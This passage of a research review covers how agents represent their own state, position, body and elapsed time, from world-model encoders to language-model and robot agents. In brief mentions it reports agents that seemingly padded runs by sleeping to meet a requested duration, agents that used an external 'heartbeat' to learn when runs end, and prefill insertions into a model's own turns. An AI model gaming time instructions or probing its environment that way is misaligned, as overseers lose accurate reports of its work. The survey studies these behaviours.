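Lamb and colleagues use a ring of six places to show why the method in the third row of the table falls short. Each action moves the agent one place forwards or backwards. Suppose the encoder gives opposite places the same code, so that 1 is merged with 4, 2 with 5, and 3 with 6. The agent still moves between three codes in a fixed order, so any two consecutive codes are enough to predict the action perfectly, even though the encoder doesn't distinguish one side of the ring from the other. With the arm, the one-step method similarly merged the three positions in the middle row, which were side by side but many moves apart because of virtual walls.

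Predicting over several steps can separate such places. Suppose the agent in the ring can also stay put and starts at place 1. If it is at place 4 three steps later, it must have moved at every step, including the first. If it is back at place 1, and it chose its actions at random, there is a 3 in 7 chance that it stayed put on the first step. An encoder that merges places 1 and 4 therefore predicts the first action less accurately.

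### What the guarantee requires

Lamb and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the encoder with the fewest codes recovers exactly the controllable state. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The controllable state has a finite number of values and responds to actions without chance.
- Each image contains enough information to identify it.
- The agent can get from any controllable state to any other within $D$ steps.
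- The policy that collects the data tries every action in every controllable state and ignores everything the agent can't affect.

Without the last assumption, the encoder might not ignore the television. If a person moved the arm to the right whenever a bird appeared on the screen, the bird would help to predict the action, and training would encourage the encoder to keep it. The other assumptions rule out continuous movement and irreversible damage, and make the method infeasible for an arm with many joints.

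Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two flaws in the guarantee. First, looking $D$ steps ahead is not always enough, and the number of steps needed can grow with the square of $D$. A limit of $2D^2 + D$ steps is safe, which is 21 when $D$ is 3. Second, the guarantee can also fail when an agent can return to a state only at regular intervals. In the ring without the option to stay, the agent alternates between odd and even places. It can never reach both place 1 and place 4 in the same number of steps from the same start, so even the multi-step method need not separate them.

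Levine and colleagues add a forward model, which must predict the next code from the current code and the action. This prediction fails if the encoder has merged two states from which the same action leads to different codes. In a maze with regular cycles, the original method learned a usable encoder in 1 of 20 training runs and the revised one in 19. (In the plain ring, the forward model would still leave opposite places merged, because they differ only in being odd or even. That alternates whatever the agent does, so it isn't controllable by the definition above.) Levine and colleagues describe these failures as edge cases, since a single state in which the agent can stay put should restore the original guarantee.

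### What the agent controls and what it is

The controllable state is a useful stand-in for the agent's own state, but it can include things outside the agent and leave out facts about the agent. Lamb and colleagues include in it any object the arm can push and any obstacle that blocks the arm. In another of their experiments, an agent moved through photographs of a real house while its camera tilted up or down at random. The encoder kept the agent's location and discarded the camera's tilt, although both are part of the agent's own state.

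Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, show the same effect with an agent whose body is a triangle that moves and turns on a blank background. When the agent controlled both the moving and the turning, a network could redraw the triangle sharply from the learned code, but when the triangle turned at random, the code dropped its orientation and the redrawn triangle was a blur averaged over its possible directions.

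AC-State also has only a limited ability to identify the agent's body. In a further test, each image showed nine mazes, each with an agent moving at random, and training used the actions of only one agent. After 3,000 samples, the encoder tracked that agent almost perfectly and ignored the other eight. But it processes one image at a time, so it can't detect which agent responds to the commands. It must have learned during training which maze to track, and would presumably follow the wrong agent if the mazes changed places. The people who found themselves among four identical figures had to work out anew which one they controlled.

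In other methods, engineers label the agent in the image before learning begins. SEAR, from *Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations* (2023), trains part of its representation to predict a mask, the area of the image that the robot occupies. *DEAR* (2024) also uses masks and trains the representations of the robot and its surroundings to have nothing in common. The paper reports that inaccurate masks reduce SEAR's performance but not DEAR's. AC-State needs no masks, but its self-location is still built in because its training objective targets the controllable state.

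### Is the agent easier to find than a block?

In many recent world models, an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, the embedding $z_t$, and a predictor uses the current embedding and the action to predict the next embedding. These models don't use masks or predict actions. Training the encoder and predictor together can cause collapse, where the encoder gives every image the same embedding and the predictions are perfect but useless. *DINO-WM* (2024) avoids this by using a fixed encoder already trained on more than 100 million images. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) train the encoder from scratch and require the embeddings to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution in every direction.

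Ivashkov and colleagues prevent collapse by predicting actions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \hat a_t - a_t \rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in the predicted embedding, and the second is the error in the action inferred from two consecutive embeddings. In a test with one controlled dot and another that moved at random, the model's embeddings encoded the controlled dot but not the random one. Encoding the random dot would have made the next embedding harder to predict without helping to identify the action.

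They then used linear probes to compare the two ways of preventing collapse. In one task, the agent is a dot that pushes a T-shaped block, and in the other, it is a robot arm that moves a cube. The table gives the share of variance the probes explained.

| Quantity | Predicting actions | Spreading out embeddings | No protection against collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dot (the agent), position | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.293 |
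| Block, position | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.352 |
| Block, orientation | 0.664 | 0.931 | 0.202 |
| Arm's gripper, position | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.902 |
| Cube, position | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.706 |

In the middle column, the agent is not consistently easier to locate than the object. The block is slightly easier to locate than the dot, but the gripper is slightly easier to locate than the cube. Maes and colleagues likewise found that linear probes located the block slightly better than the agent, both in their own model and in DINO-WM. Predicting actions favours the agent in the block task, mostly over the block's orientation. An action moves the dot at once but moves the block only on contact, so a one-step prediction depends mainly on the dot. In the cube task, the results for the gripper and the cube are almost the same.

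The arm's joint angles and speeds are harder to recover than the position of its hand. Maes and colleagues probed three models, and in all of them the predicted hand position had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the true one. For their own model, the correlation was 0.71 for joint angles and only 0.10 for joint speeds. DINO-WM did better, with 0.81 and 0.76. A still image doesn't show speed, so a probe presumably has to guess it from how the arm usually moves in a given pose. Ivashkov and colleagues recovered the joint angles of a simple two-jointed arm almost perfectly, so the difficulty with angles isn't general.

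These scores show what the encoders kept from an image in which the agent was visible. They don't show that the models inferred where the agent was, and the comparisons include no untrained encoder. In a simple two-room task, a small neural-network probe explained 99.1% of the variance in the agent's position even without protection against collapse.

There is some evidence that these models use the information. To reach a goal, a planner tries out sequences of actions in the world model and picks the sequence whose final embedding is closest to the embedding of a goal picture. In the block task, the picture includes the dot, so the planner treats the agent's final position as part of the goal. With the cube, the model that predicted actions succeeded in 84% of trials, and the one that spread out its embeddings succeeded in 59%. But better probe scores don't guarantee better planning. In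 the two-room task, the model of Maes and colleagues encoded the agent's position as accurately as a rival model did but planned worse. They attribute this to the model's predictions or to the planning procedure. Neither team altered the agent's position inside an embedding to see whether the plan changed.

When the camera is mounted on the robot, the robot usually isn't in the picture, and its movement appears as a change of view. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) describes a navigation model that predicts embeddings of the near future. Decoders could recover free space and object layout from one predicted embedding, and the robot's own motion from four consecutive ones. Training the model to make these predictions reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 18.05% to 13.45%.

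### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

An agent without an explicit world model may still have learned one, as the Sokoban agents did in part. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have done so. Their agent receives the full state of its environment and a goal made of up to $n$ steps, such as visiting certain states in order. It succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy would. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, with an error of at most

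$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof recovers transition probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot in the corridor has slippery wheels, so a command to step right from cell 4 takes it to cell 5 only 70% of the time. The robot can meet its goal in two ways. It can switch on a red lamp and then, in 100 attempts to step right from cell 4, reach cell 5 at most $k$ times, or it can switch on a green lamp and then reach cell 5 more than $k$ times. A capable agent chooses green if $k$ is 50 and red if $k$ is 90. Its choice changes at a $k$ of about 70, which reveals the probability that the step succeeds. This goal has 201 steps, two for each attempt and one for the lamp. With $n = 201$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula guarantees an error of less than 5 percentage points.

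The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step, because these agents can act perfectly without their choices revealing any of these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe.

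The theorem establishes a model of the consequences of the agent's actions, which need not be a model of the agent. In the corridor, "step right in state 4 leads to state 5" describes the robot's own movement, because the states are the robot's positions. If an operator in a distant control room instead used an equally unreliable crane to move a crate between ten bays, the table of probabilities could be identical, but it would describe the crate and contain nothing about the operator.

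The table also doesn't separate the body from its surroundings, because a 70% chance of moving could result from worn wheels or a wet floor. It covers actions the agent would never take, but it doesn't predict which action the agent will choose, so it isn't a model of the agent's own decisions. In the original theorem, the agent receives its state as input, so when that state includes the robot's cell number, the agent is given its own location.

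Within these limits, the table is a self-model in the sense used here, since it predicts the results of the agent's actions. Recovering it requires only the agent's choices, so there is no risk that a probe computed part of it. But Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

A real agent may also have a much patchier model than the theorem suggests. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that agents competent at every goal are generally impossible, and that an agent needs an accurate model only of the transitions on which it performs well. A legged robot that walks well but can't get up after a fall might predict its leg movements accurately when walking and very poorly when lying on its back.

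## Position, body and time in language-model agents, 2023–2026

A language-model agent acts over many steps by calling software tools, using a computer or driving a robot. It usually has a transcript instead of the recurrent state that most agents in earlier sections carried. At every step, the model receives its instructions, its earlier output and the results of its actions as one long text. That text may state a fact about the agent, in which case a probe that recovers the fact shows only that the model has encoded its input.

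### A symbol on the grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal in grids 7 to 15 cells wide. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one token (the unit in which a language model reads text) per cell. It always included the agent's position, marked by one symbol, and the goal, marked by another. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest.

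Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity at the last three tokens before it began to reason. They trained probes to use this activity and a cell's coordinates to classify the cell as agent, goal, wall or open floor. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. They conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

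The linear probe's low score is weak evidence for that. With activity $z$, its score for "the agent is at $(x, y)$" is

$$s(x,y) = w\cdot z + ux + vy + b,$$

so moving one cell to the right changes the score by $u$ wherever the agent really is. The probe has no way to compare the cell in question with a stored position, even if the network stores both coordinates in the simplest linear form. A fairer test would ask a linear probe for the agent's coordinates directly.

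The non-linear probe labelled the agent's true cell "agent" in 72% to 100% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often gave neighbouring cells the same label. The team may have encouraged this by repeating the rare classes in training until all classes were equally common. When the probe had to name a single cell, it was right less often on larger grids. Even so, its average error on 15-by-15 grids was below two steps, compared with about 7.5 for always guessing the centre if every cell were equally likely.

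After the model had reasoned, decoding accuracy for the map's cells fell from 75% to 60%, while accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5% (guessing gives 25%). Activity from before the reasoning was better for decoding sequences of five or more moves, but it gave all five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the surroundings to the coming action. The shift may be less dramatic than it sounds, because the first set of tokens comes just after the grid and the second just after a passage in which the model has usually chosen a move. The model can still attend to the grid from the later tokens, so it does not need to copy the map there.

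It is also unclear whether the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves. In preliminary experiments, the team replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Replacing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had found the map had no effect on the model's moves. Replacements changed the moves only when made across all layers at once, at either the grid's tokens or the token just before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is close to showing the model a different grid.

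The model's moves were also optimal more often on the real grid (about 87%) than on the decoded one (82.5%). Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded one, which Arghal and colleagues interpret as the model acting sensibly on a blurred map. But on fairly open ground, about two of the four moves bring an agent closer to its goal, so nearly half of the mistakes would also be right if the agent were put in a random place.

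When fog hid the cells the agent had not yet seen, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model of late 2025, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Arghal and colleagues give no success rates for either model. The foggy grid still marked the agent's cell, so these failures don't show that the models had lost track of their location. The models rarely reasoned about their past moves, which suggests a problem with exploring. A text version of path integration could test self-location by removing the agent's symbol and giving the model only its starting cell and a list of its moves.

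### Where is the robot's hand?

Engineers build a vision-language-action model by taking a model trained on pictures and text and training it further, usually on demonstrations, to output a robot's movements. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) reports that almost all recent models also receive the state of the robot's body, mostly as a single reading from the current moment.

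Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted linear probes to four vision-language-action models. The probes explained 81% to 100% of the variance in the hand's position and 53% to 99% in its orientation, and predicted almost perfectly whether the gripper was open. Three of the models could receive body readings as input, so their scores are little evidence that they inferred these values. OpenVLA's scores lie within the same ranges and are better evidence, because it receives one camera image and no body readings. It must infer the hand's position from the image, as the encoders in learned world models do. The study didn't probe for joint angles or compare OpenVLA with an untrained network.

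Buurmeijer and colleagues also altered the models' activity, but along the directions that encode actions. Pushing the activity along the "move up" direction changed the commanded upward movement roughly in proportion to the size of the push. These directions therefore affect what the robot does, but the result doesn't show whether a model relies on its representation of where the hand is. To test that, one could shift the represented position 5 centimetres to the left of the true one and see whether the hand lands 5 centimetres too far to the right.

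*Think Proprioceptively* (2026) reports that giving a model body readings only at the final stage, where it produces actions, worked no better than leaving them out. The readings helped when they were converted into tokens that passed through the language model along with the instruction.

Other researchers probed for facts about what the robot is doing. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used OpenVLA's internal activity to predict whether the robot had grasped the bowl and what it should move towards, with over 90% accuracy in most layers. The figure is less impressive than it looks because the team kept labels that were true in as few as 1% of frames, and always answering "no" would score well on those.

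Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, asked whether the model represents the results of its actions, which would make it a self-model in the sense used here. Their probes predicted how the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps, and did better with OpenVLA's internal activity than with its encoding of the current image. They also found hints that this ability grew with training. But the internal activity also reflects the movement the model is about to make, which the image doesn't show. A probe that detects a planned leftward movement can learn to predict that the arm will soon be further left, even if OpenVLA doesn't represent that result. Giving the image-based probe the chosen action as well would remove this advantage.

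### Progress without a clock

A robot's place in its task is close to its place in time. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, looked for the fraction of a task still to come,

$$\tau_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T},$$

in $\pi_{0.5}$, one of the models that Buurmeijer's team had probed. Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ the length of the run. A linear probe explained 95% of the variance. A probe also worked, though less well, on the vision-language model from which $\pi_{0.5}$ was built, before any training on robots.

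The model receives only the current image, body readings and instruction, so the probe must be detecting progress from the scene, where a bowl halfway to a plate means the task is half done. The result is therefore not evidence that the model has an internal clock. When the team edited the instruction to name a different object, the probe's output hardly changed.

The researchers then shifted the activity in the first layer to represent a point one fifth of the task later. The output of the probes on later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not become those of a later stage. Progress can therefore be decoded, but the test did not show that the robot uses it. The test was small (five demonstrations), and an effect was hard to produce because the image and the body readings still showed the earlier stage.

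The probe can still help detect failed runs. In a follow-up, *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a monitor compares the decoded progress with the time that successful runs usually take. If successful runs last 100 steps on average, the probe should read about 0.4 remaining at step 60. If it reads 0.7, the robot is 0.3 behind schedule and has probably failed. The monitor gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one about 78% of the time, both in simulation and on real robots. The elapsed time comes from the monitor, not from the robot's model.

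### Guessing a body from sensor readings

In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose model could infer what body it had. They connected Gemini 2.0 Flash to a wheeled robot's camera, laser scanner, motion sensors and wheel encoders without telling it about the hardware. As the robot drove around for three and a half minutes, the model repeatedly guessed what it was, how big it was, how it moved and where it was. Each prompt included the model's previous guess.

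Another language model marked the answers from 0 to 5. The first answer, "static sensing unit", scored 0 for identity. Later answers described a mobile indoor robot and scored about 4, and the average identity score was 3.27. The size guesses averaged 24 centimetres long, 34 wide and 34 high. The team's reported errors imply that the robot was about 54 long, 58 wide and 23 high. The guesses still scored 3.14 on average, because the marker judged whether they were plausible.

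Without the camera, the model's score for identity fell to 1.66, and it often misidentified itself as a hovering drone. Its memory of its body consisted of its previous guesses, included as text in the prompt. Without them, its scores swung between 0 and 5.

Readings from a laser scanner and wheel encoders already suggest a robot, so the model may have drawn much of its answer from general knowledge about machines. The four-legged robot of 2006 and Nico learned about themselves by trying actions and watching what happened. This model could not do that because a separate mapping program drove its robot. The result also concerns a model from early 2025, but more recent vision-language models still scored near chance when they had to match joint angles to a body.

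### Working for exactly an hour

Time is harder for a language model to infer from text than position, because tokens don't by themselves show how much time has passed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that in multi-step agent settings, models' estimates of how long their own tasks take were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested newer agents on 222 tasks, including science questions, programming and automated research. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in the coding tool Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex. Each agent did every task three times, with instructions to work for three different lengths of time, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. In separate tests, the agents forecast how long a task would take them, or estimated how long a finished one had taken. The "typical miss" is

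$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big|\ln(\hat T_i/T_i)\big|\Big),$$

so both 5 minutes and 20 minutes count as a miss of 2 when the right answer is 10.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical miss, requested time | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
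| Typical miss, forecast | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Typical miss, looking back without time cues | about 2.6 | 5.38 | about 2.6 |

All three agents could check a clock, so the first three rows measure how well they used it and how closely they followed the instruction, rather than whether they had a sense of time. On one hard question, for example, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started counting from there and answered at 15 minutes. Swapping the two coding tools made little difference, so the gap between Fable and Astra comes mainly from the models. Agents that finished on time didn't necessarily work throughout. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep.

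The last row is the closest test of whether an agent knows the time without a clock. For 23 finished tasks, the researchers removed time stamps and other cues from the transcripts. Sol's typical miss rose from 1.07 to 5.38, and Astra's and Fable's errors grew 2.5-fold and 1.9-fold. The agents had evidently been reading the time from their transcripts. But the same step also removed the models' hidden reasoning, which is most of the evidence of how long a run lasted on a science question, where an agent does little except think. This may be why most of Sol's and Astra's error came from such questions. Excluding those questions, the typical misses were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra, so the agents could still make a fair estimate, perhaps from the amount of work in the transcript. In an earlier test in Claude Code, the number of visible events had a correlation of 0.91 with the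 running time.

An agent can track remaining steps more easily than remaining seconds because it can count the turns in its transcript. In the job negotiations of *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents closed nearly every deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in real time, they often did much better if each prompt stated how much time was left. A counter in the prompt then supplies the remaining time, like the extra input that Pardo's team gave its agents.

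Language-model agents can fail to account for elapsed time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested how well 18 models decide whether to look something up again after a pause in a conversation. The models often relied on stale information or repeated a search they didn't need. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that these failures continued even when the messages carried time stamps.

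Agents may also use external signals to track time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation into agents that used a "heartbeat" signal from outside to find out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also describe two studies of other budgets. BATS gives agents an explicit limit on tool calls, and BAGEN asks agents to estimate the resources they still need. Neither description establishes whether an agent can judge how much space is left in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

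### Which turns are mine?

A language model receives its past actions as text, in turns labelled as its own. Anyone who controls the transcript can insert text the model didn't write under that label, which is called prefilling. The model is then in a similar position to Wu and Xiao's agents, which received their own message and their partner's in random order.

Early tests of whether language models can recognise their own writing gave mixed results. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below a 90% baseline when asked whether they had written a passage, and they rarely answered "yes". *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes research in which a version of Llama 3 trained as an assistant recognised its own text, while the version without that training did poorly. The same research found a direction in the model's activity that made it claim or disclaim authorship.

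Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that argued against choices a model made consistently, such as indie games over blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never said its own text was inserted. The strongest form of questioning raised detection to 95% for inserted reasoning. In another test, the team replaced single turns in ordinary conversations with turns from other sources. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked a replacement turn as more suspicious than an original about 80% of the time. Models asked only to continue the conversation almost never mentioned the replacement.

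The results for records of actions were more confusing. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the models at distinguishing its own transcripts of programming work from others', but it was near chance on chats. GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, while Opus 4.6 rarely claimed any work and denied producing most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in the transcripts, and removing them changed its answers. The models seem to infer authorship from whatever clues are available.

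Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a sign of recognition that doesn't depend on asking. They measured how uncertain a model is about the next token,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Each of five models was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's answers to the same questions. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at 70 billion. In OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, it was missing from the base model and appeared once training on assistant replies began.

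Familiarity could explain much of this. A model's own text contains few tokens to which it assigns low probability, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found an internal signal that tracks how unlikely the latest token was. Raising the signal made the model more uncertain, and lowering it made the model less uncertain. A model could respond this way without representing the text as its own.

Their last experiment tests explicit recognition in Llama 3.1 70B. When asked to "think of a food", the model has largely settled on one before it writes a word, and its activity at the question's tokens reflects the choice. The researchers let the model answer freely, then replaced that activity with activity from a question about haggis. For all eight topics tested, the model then reported that someone had inserted the start of its answer, at least for some timing of the swap. Conversely, when the researchers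 had inserted an opening about haggis, supplying the matching activity made the model accept the text as its own. Across five topics, this reduced the probability of reporting an insertion to below 1% in four and to 16% in the fifth. The effect did not pass through the surprise signal. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models check what they wrote against what they had intended to write.

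This is much better evidence than a correct guess about authorship, because it shows that the model's report depends on a comparison between an intention and the text. But the activity at the question's tokens depends only on the text up to that point, so it would be the same whoever wrote the answer. The model seems to check whether it would have given the answer, rather than remember giving it. If so, a model that happened to pick an unusual food should deny writing its answer.

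## Whether the embodied results predict self-representation in language-model agents

The agent on the dark track had to stop at a particular place without receiving its position as input, and it learned to track its position. Policies trained on many different bodies learned to adjust to a locked knee or a missing lower leg. These results suggest that when a task requires information about the agent that the input doesn't supply, agents tend to learn to infer it. Long jobs for language-model agents often require such information without supplying it. An agent that spends hours repairing software should act differently depending on what it has already changed, which commands it may run and how much of its budget is left. If the same pattern holds for language models, those trained on such jobs should learn to track these things.

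A hypothetical task shows what an agent would gain from knowing its tool-call limit. The agent's code contains one bug, and each check uses one call and has a 50% chance of finding and fixing it. The agent gets no reward unless it saves a call to submit its work. With a limit of four calls, it can check three times, which removes the bug with probability 1 − 1/8 = 87.5%. With a limit of ten, it can check nine times and reach 99.8%. If the two limits are equally likely and the agent can't tell which applies, it does best to submit after three checks every time. Knowing the limit would raise its average success from 87.5% to 93.7%, so training rewards working out the limit, provided that the agent can observe something that indicates it.

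The rule has exceptions, because a task can require information that training fails to extract from the input. The navigation agent with a colour camera and no position sensor needed to know its position but never learned to work it out by sight. Language-model agents have an advantage here because their transcripts preserve their past actions, but this also reduces their need to form a separate record of those actions.

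### Waving at a security camera

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued that acting would make language models more self-aware. They started from active inference, a theory in which animals both learn and act to reduce the difference between what they expect to sense and what they sense. In their view, language models fit this theory except that they hardly ever perceive the results of their outputs. People carry out plans that a model wrote, and its text ends up on web pages, but little of this reached the model in training. They predicted that developers would, for commercial reasons, let models perceive more of these results.

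Their thought experiment replaces a person's senses with the pictures from dozens of security cameras. The person could find themselves in the pictures using a description of their appearance, such as their hair colour. Waving a hand and watching for the movement would also be highly effective. Nico identified its reflection by moving, and an ideal player identifies itself among four identical figures in the same way.

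The example helps answer the objection that a language model reads about AI before it ever acts. Researchers use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and a model could acquire much of this from text. For example, it can read that language models have limited context windows, then correctly report that it has one. (Kulveit and colleagues note that a 2023 study of situational awareness by Berglund and colleagues left open which stage of training matters most.) But such knowledge is like the hair colour, because it fits many models. A model can't learn from text written before a run how many tokens that run has used. Correct reports of facts that change from run to run are therefore much better evidence that a model tracks itself than correct reports of facts it could have read.

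Reinforcement learning on agentic tasks only partly closes the loop between a model's actions and its learning. The model acts and observes the results during training, but what it does after release doesn't necessarily change its weights. Kulveit and colleagues consider this a minimal version of the loop. Feedback during training may be enough for a model to learn to track a budget or a set of permissions, since LocoFormer learned to adapt to unfamiliar bodies entirely in simulation.

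### What would count as a body

Another objection is that a language model has no body to represent. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) describes dialogue agents as disembodied because they don't interact continuously with a lasting, spatial world through a body confined to one part of it. *Transforming Agency* (2024) argues that accepting images as well as text gives a model more kinds of input but not a sensorimotor body. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) concludes that a language model has no sensorimotor coupling, the continuous link in which a system's actions change what it senses and what it senses guides its actions.

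This is a fair description of a model that answers a single question. It fits an agent less well, because the output of each command becomes part of the agent's next input and can change its later actions. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish having a tangible body from interacting physically with the world, and argue that language models are embodied in the second sense. Shanahan also recognises virtual embodiment as a distinct form.

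*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2025) offers a more precise standard among the indicators it derives from scientific theories of consciousness. To meet its embodiment indicator, a system must model how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and use this model in perception or control. Controlling a virtual body can qualify, but the Go-playing program AlphaGo doesn't meet the indicator because it searched through the consequences of its moves only to plan.

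In perception, such a model distinguishes the changes a system caused from those it didn't. Suppose a coding agent edits two lines of a file and later finds that five have changed. If it predicted the effect of its own edit, it can attribute the other three to someone else. But if nobody else ever touched the files during training, it had no reason to learn the distinction. Butlin and colleagues raised a similar doubt about a simulated rodent whose surroundings never changed by themselves.

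*Agent AI Towards a Holistic Intelligence* (2024) claims that its agents already satisfy this principle because they learn how their actions relate to outcomes. This claim is too generous, because any reinforcement learning agent learns from outcomes, even one with no model of them, and the indicator requires both a model and a particular use of it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* lists evidence that would help, such as a system that anticipates how its actions will change its input and registers surprise when the input doesn't change as expected.

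What a body does may predict the results of training better than what it is made of. In the robot experiments, the body determined what each command would achieve, and the robot often had to find this out by trying. A language-model agent's tools, permissions and context length similarly determine what its commands achieve. An agent without permission to write to a folder resembles a robot with a locked knee, because its command has no effect. One refusal should be enough for the agent to look for another way.

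The comparison also suggests that an agent will learn to identify its limits while working only if those limits vary during training, as LocoFormer's bodies did. However, an agent's prompt usually lists its tools, whereas LocoFormer received no description of its body. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that embodiment may matter because it helps a system form a concept of itself and a boundary between itself and the world. Permissions could help an agent form such a boundary, though nobody has shown that they do.

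### Networks that predict their own activity

Even a network without a body has internal activity that it could model. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained classifiers to predict some of their own activations while they learned their ordinary task. The training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2$$

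where $L_c$ is the error on the task, $a$ lists $n$ of the network's activations, $\hat a$ is its prediction of them, and $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of each part. Both $\hat a$ and $a$ depend on the network's weights, so a network can reduce the second term by predicting itself better or by becoming easier to predict.

The networks became simpler on handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews. Their final-layer weights clustered more tightly, and an estimate of their effective number of parameters fell. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, but rose a little on the film reviews. The smallest digit networks failed to learn the digits when training heavily emphasized self-prediction.

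The result supports the idea that a self-model could be useful without a body, but it's weaker evidence that the networks learned anything about themselves. If a network halves all its activations and all its predictions, the squared error falls to a quarter, even though the predictions are no more accurate relative to the size of the activations. For the digits and the reviews, the layer that made the predictions also received the activations it had to predict, so it could have reduced the error to zero by copying them. Comparing these networks with others trained to keep their activations small, rather than to predict them, would show how much of the effect depends on self-prediction.

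Premakumar and colleagues suggest that a network that predicts itself may also be easier for others to predict, which would help with cooperation, but they didn't test this. Their result gives a reason why a self-model might help an agent. It doesn't show that ordinary agentic training would produce one, because engineers built the self-prediction in.

### Copies and characters

Many copies of one language model can run at once. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* asks which of them would be the person if the model qualified as one, and whether a copy with slightly different training would still be the same individual. An agent can track how many calls it has left without answering these hard questions about identity. Two copies can each represent "two calls left", just as two robots with the same policy can each represent a goal three cells ahead.

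An agent has more trouble identifying its own actions when it shares a workspace with copies of itself. If a log records that "the assistant" deleted a file, that could mean any of them. A record of its own actions will help an agent work out whether it deleted the file, but general knowledge of the model won't. The humanoid beside an identical robot faced the same problem and had to rely on its joint angles.

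A different objection is that a language model is a simulator that can play any speaker in its training data and has no identity of its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey trace this view to Janus, a writer on AI alignment, and to Shanahan and colleagues. On this view, later training selects one character, the Assistant, but does not make the model especially identify with it. The Assistant's budget would then be a fact about a character, like a fictional detective's budget.

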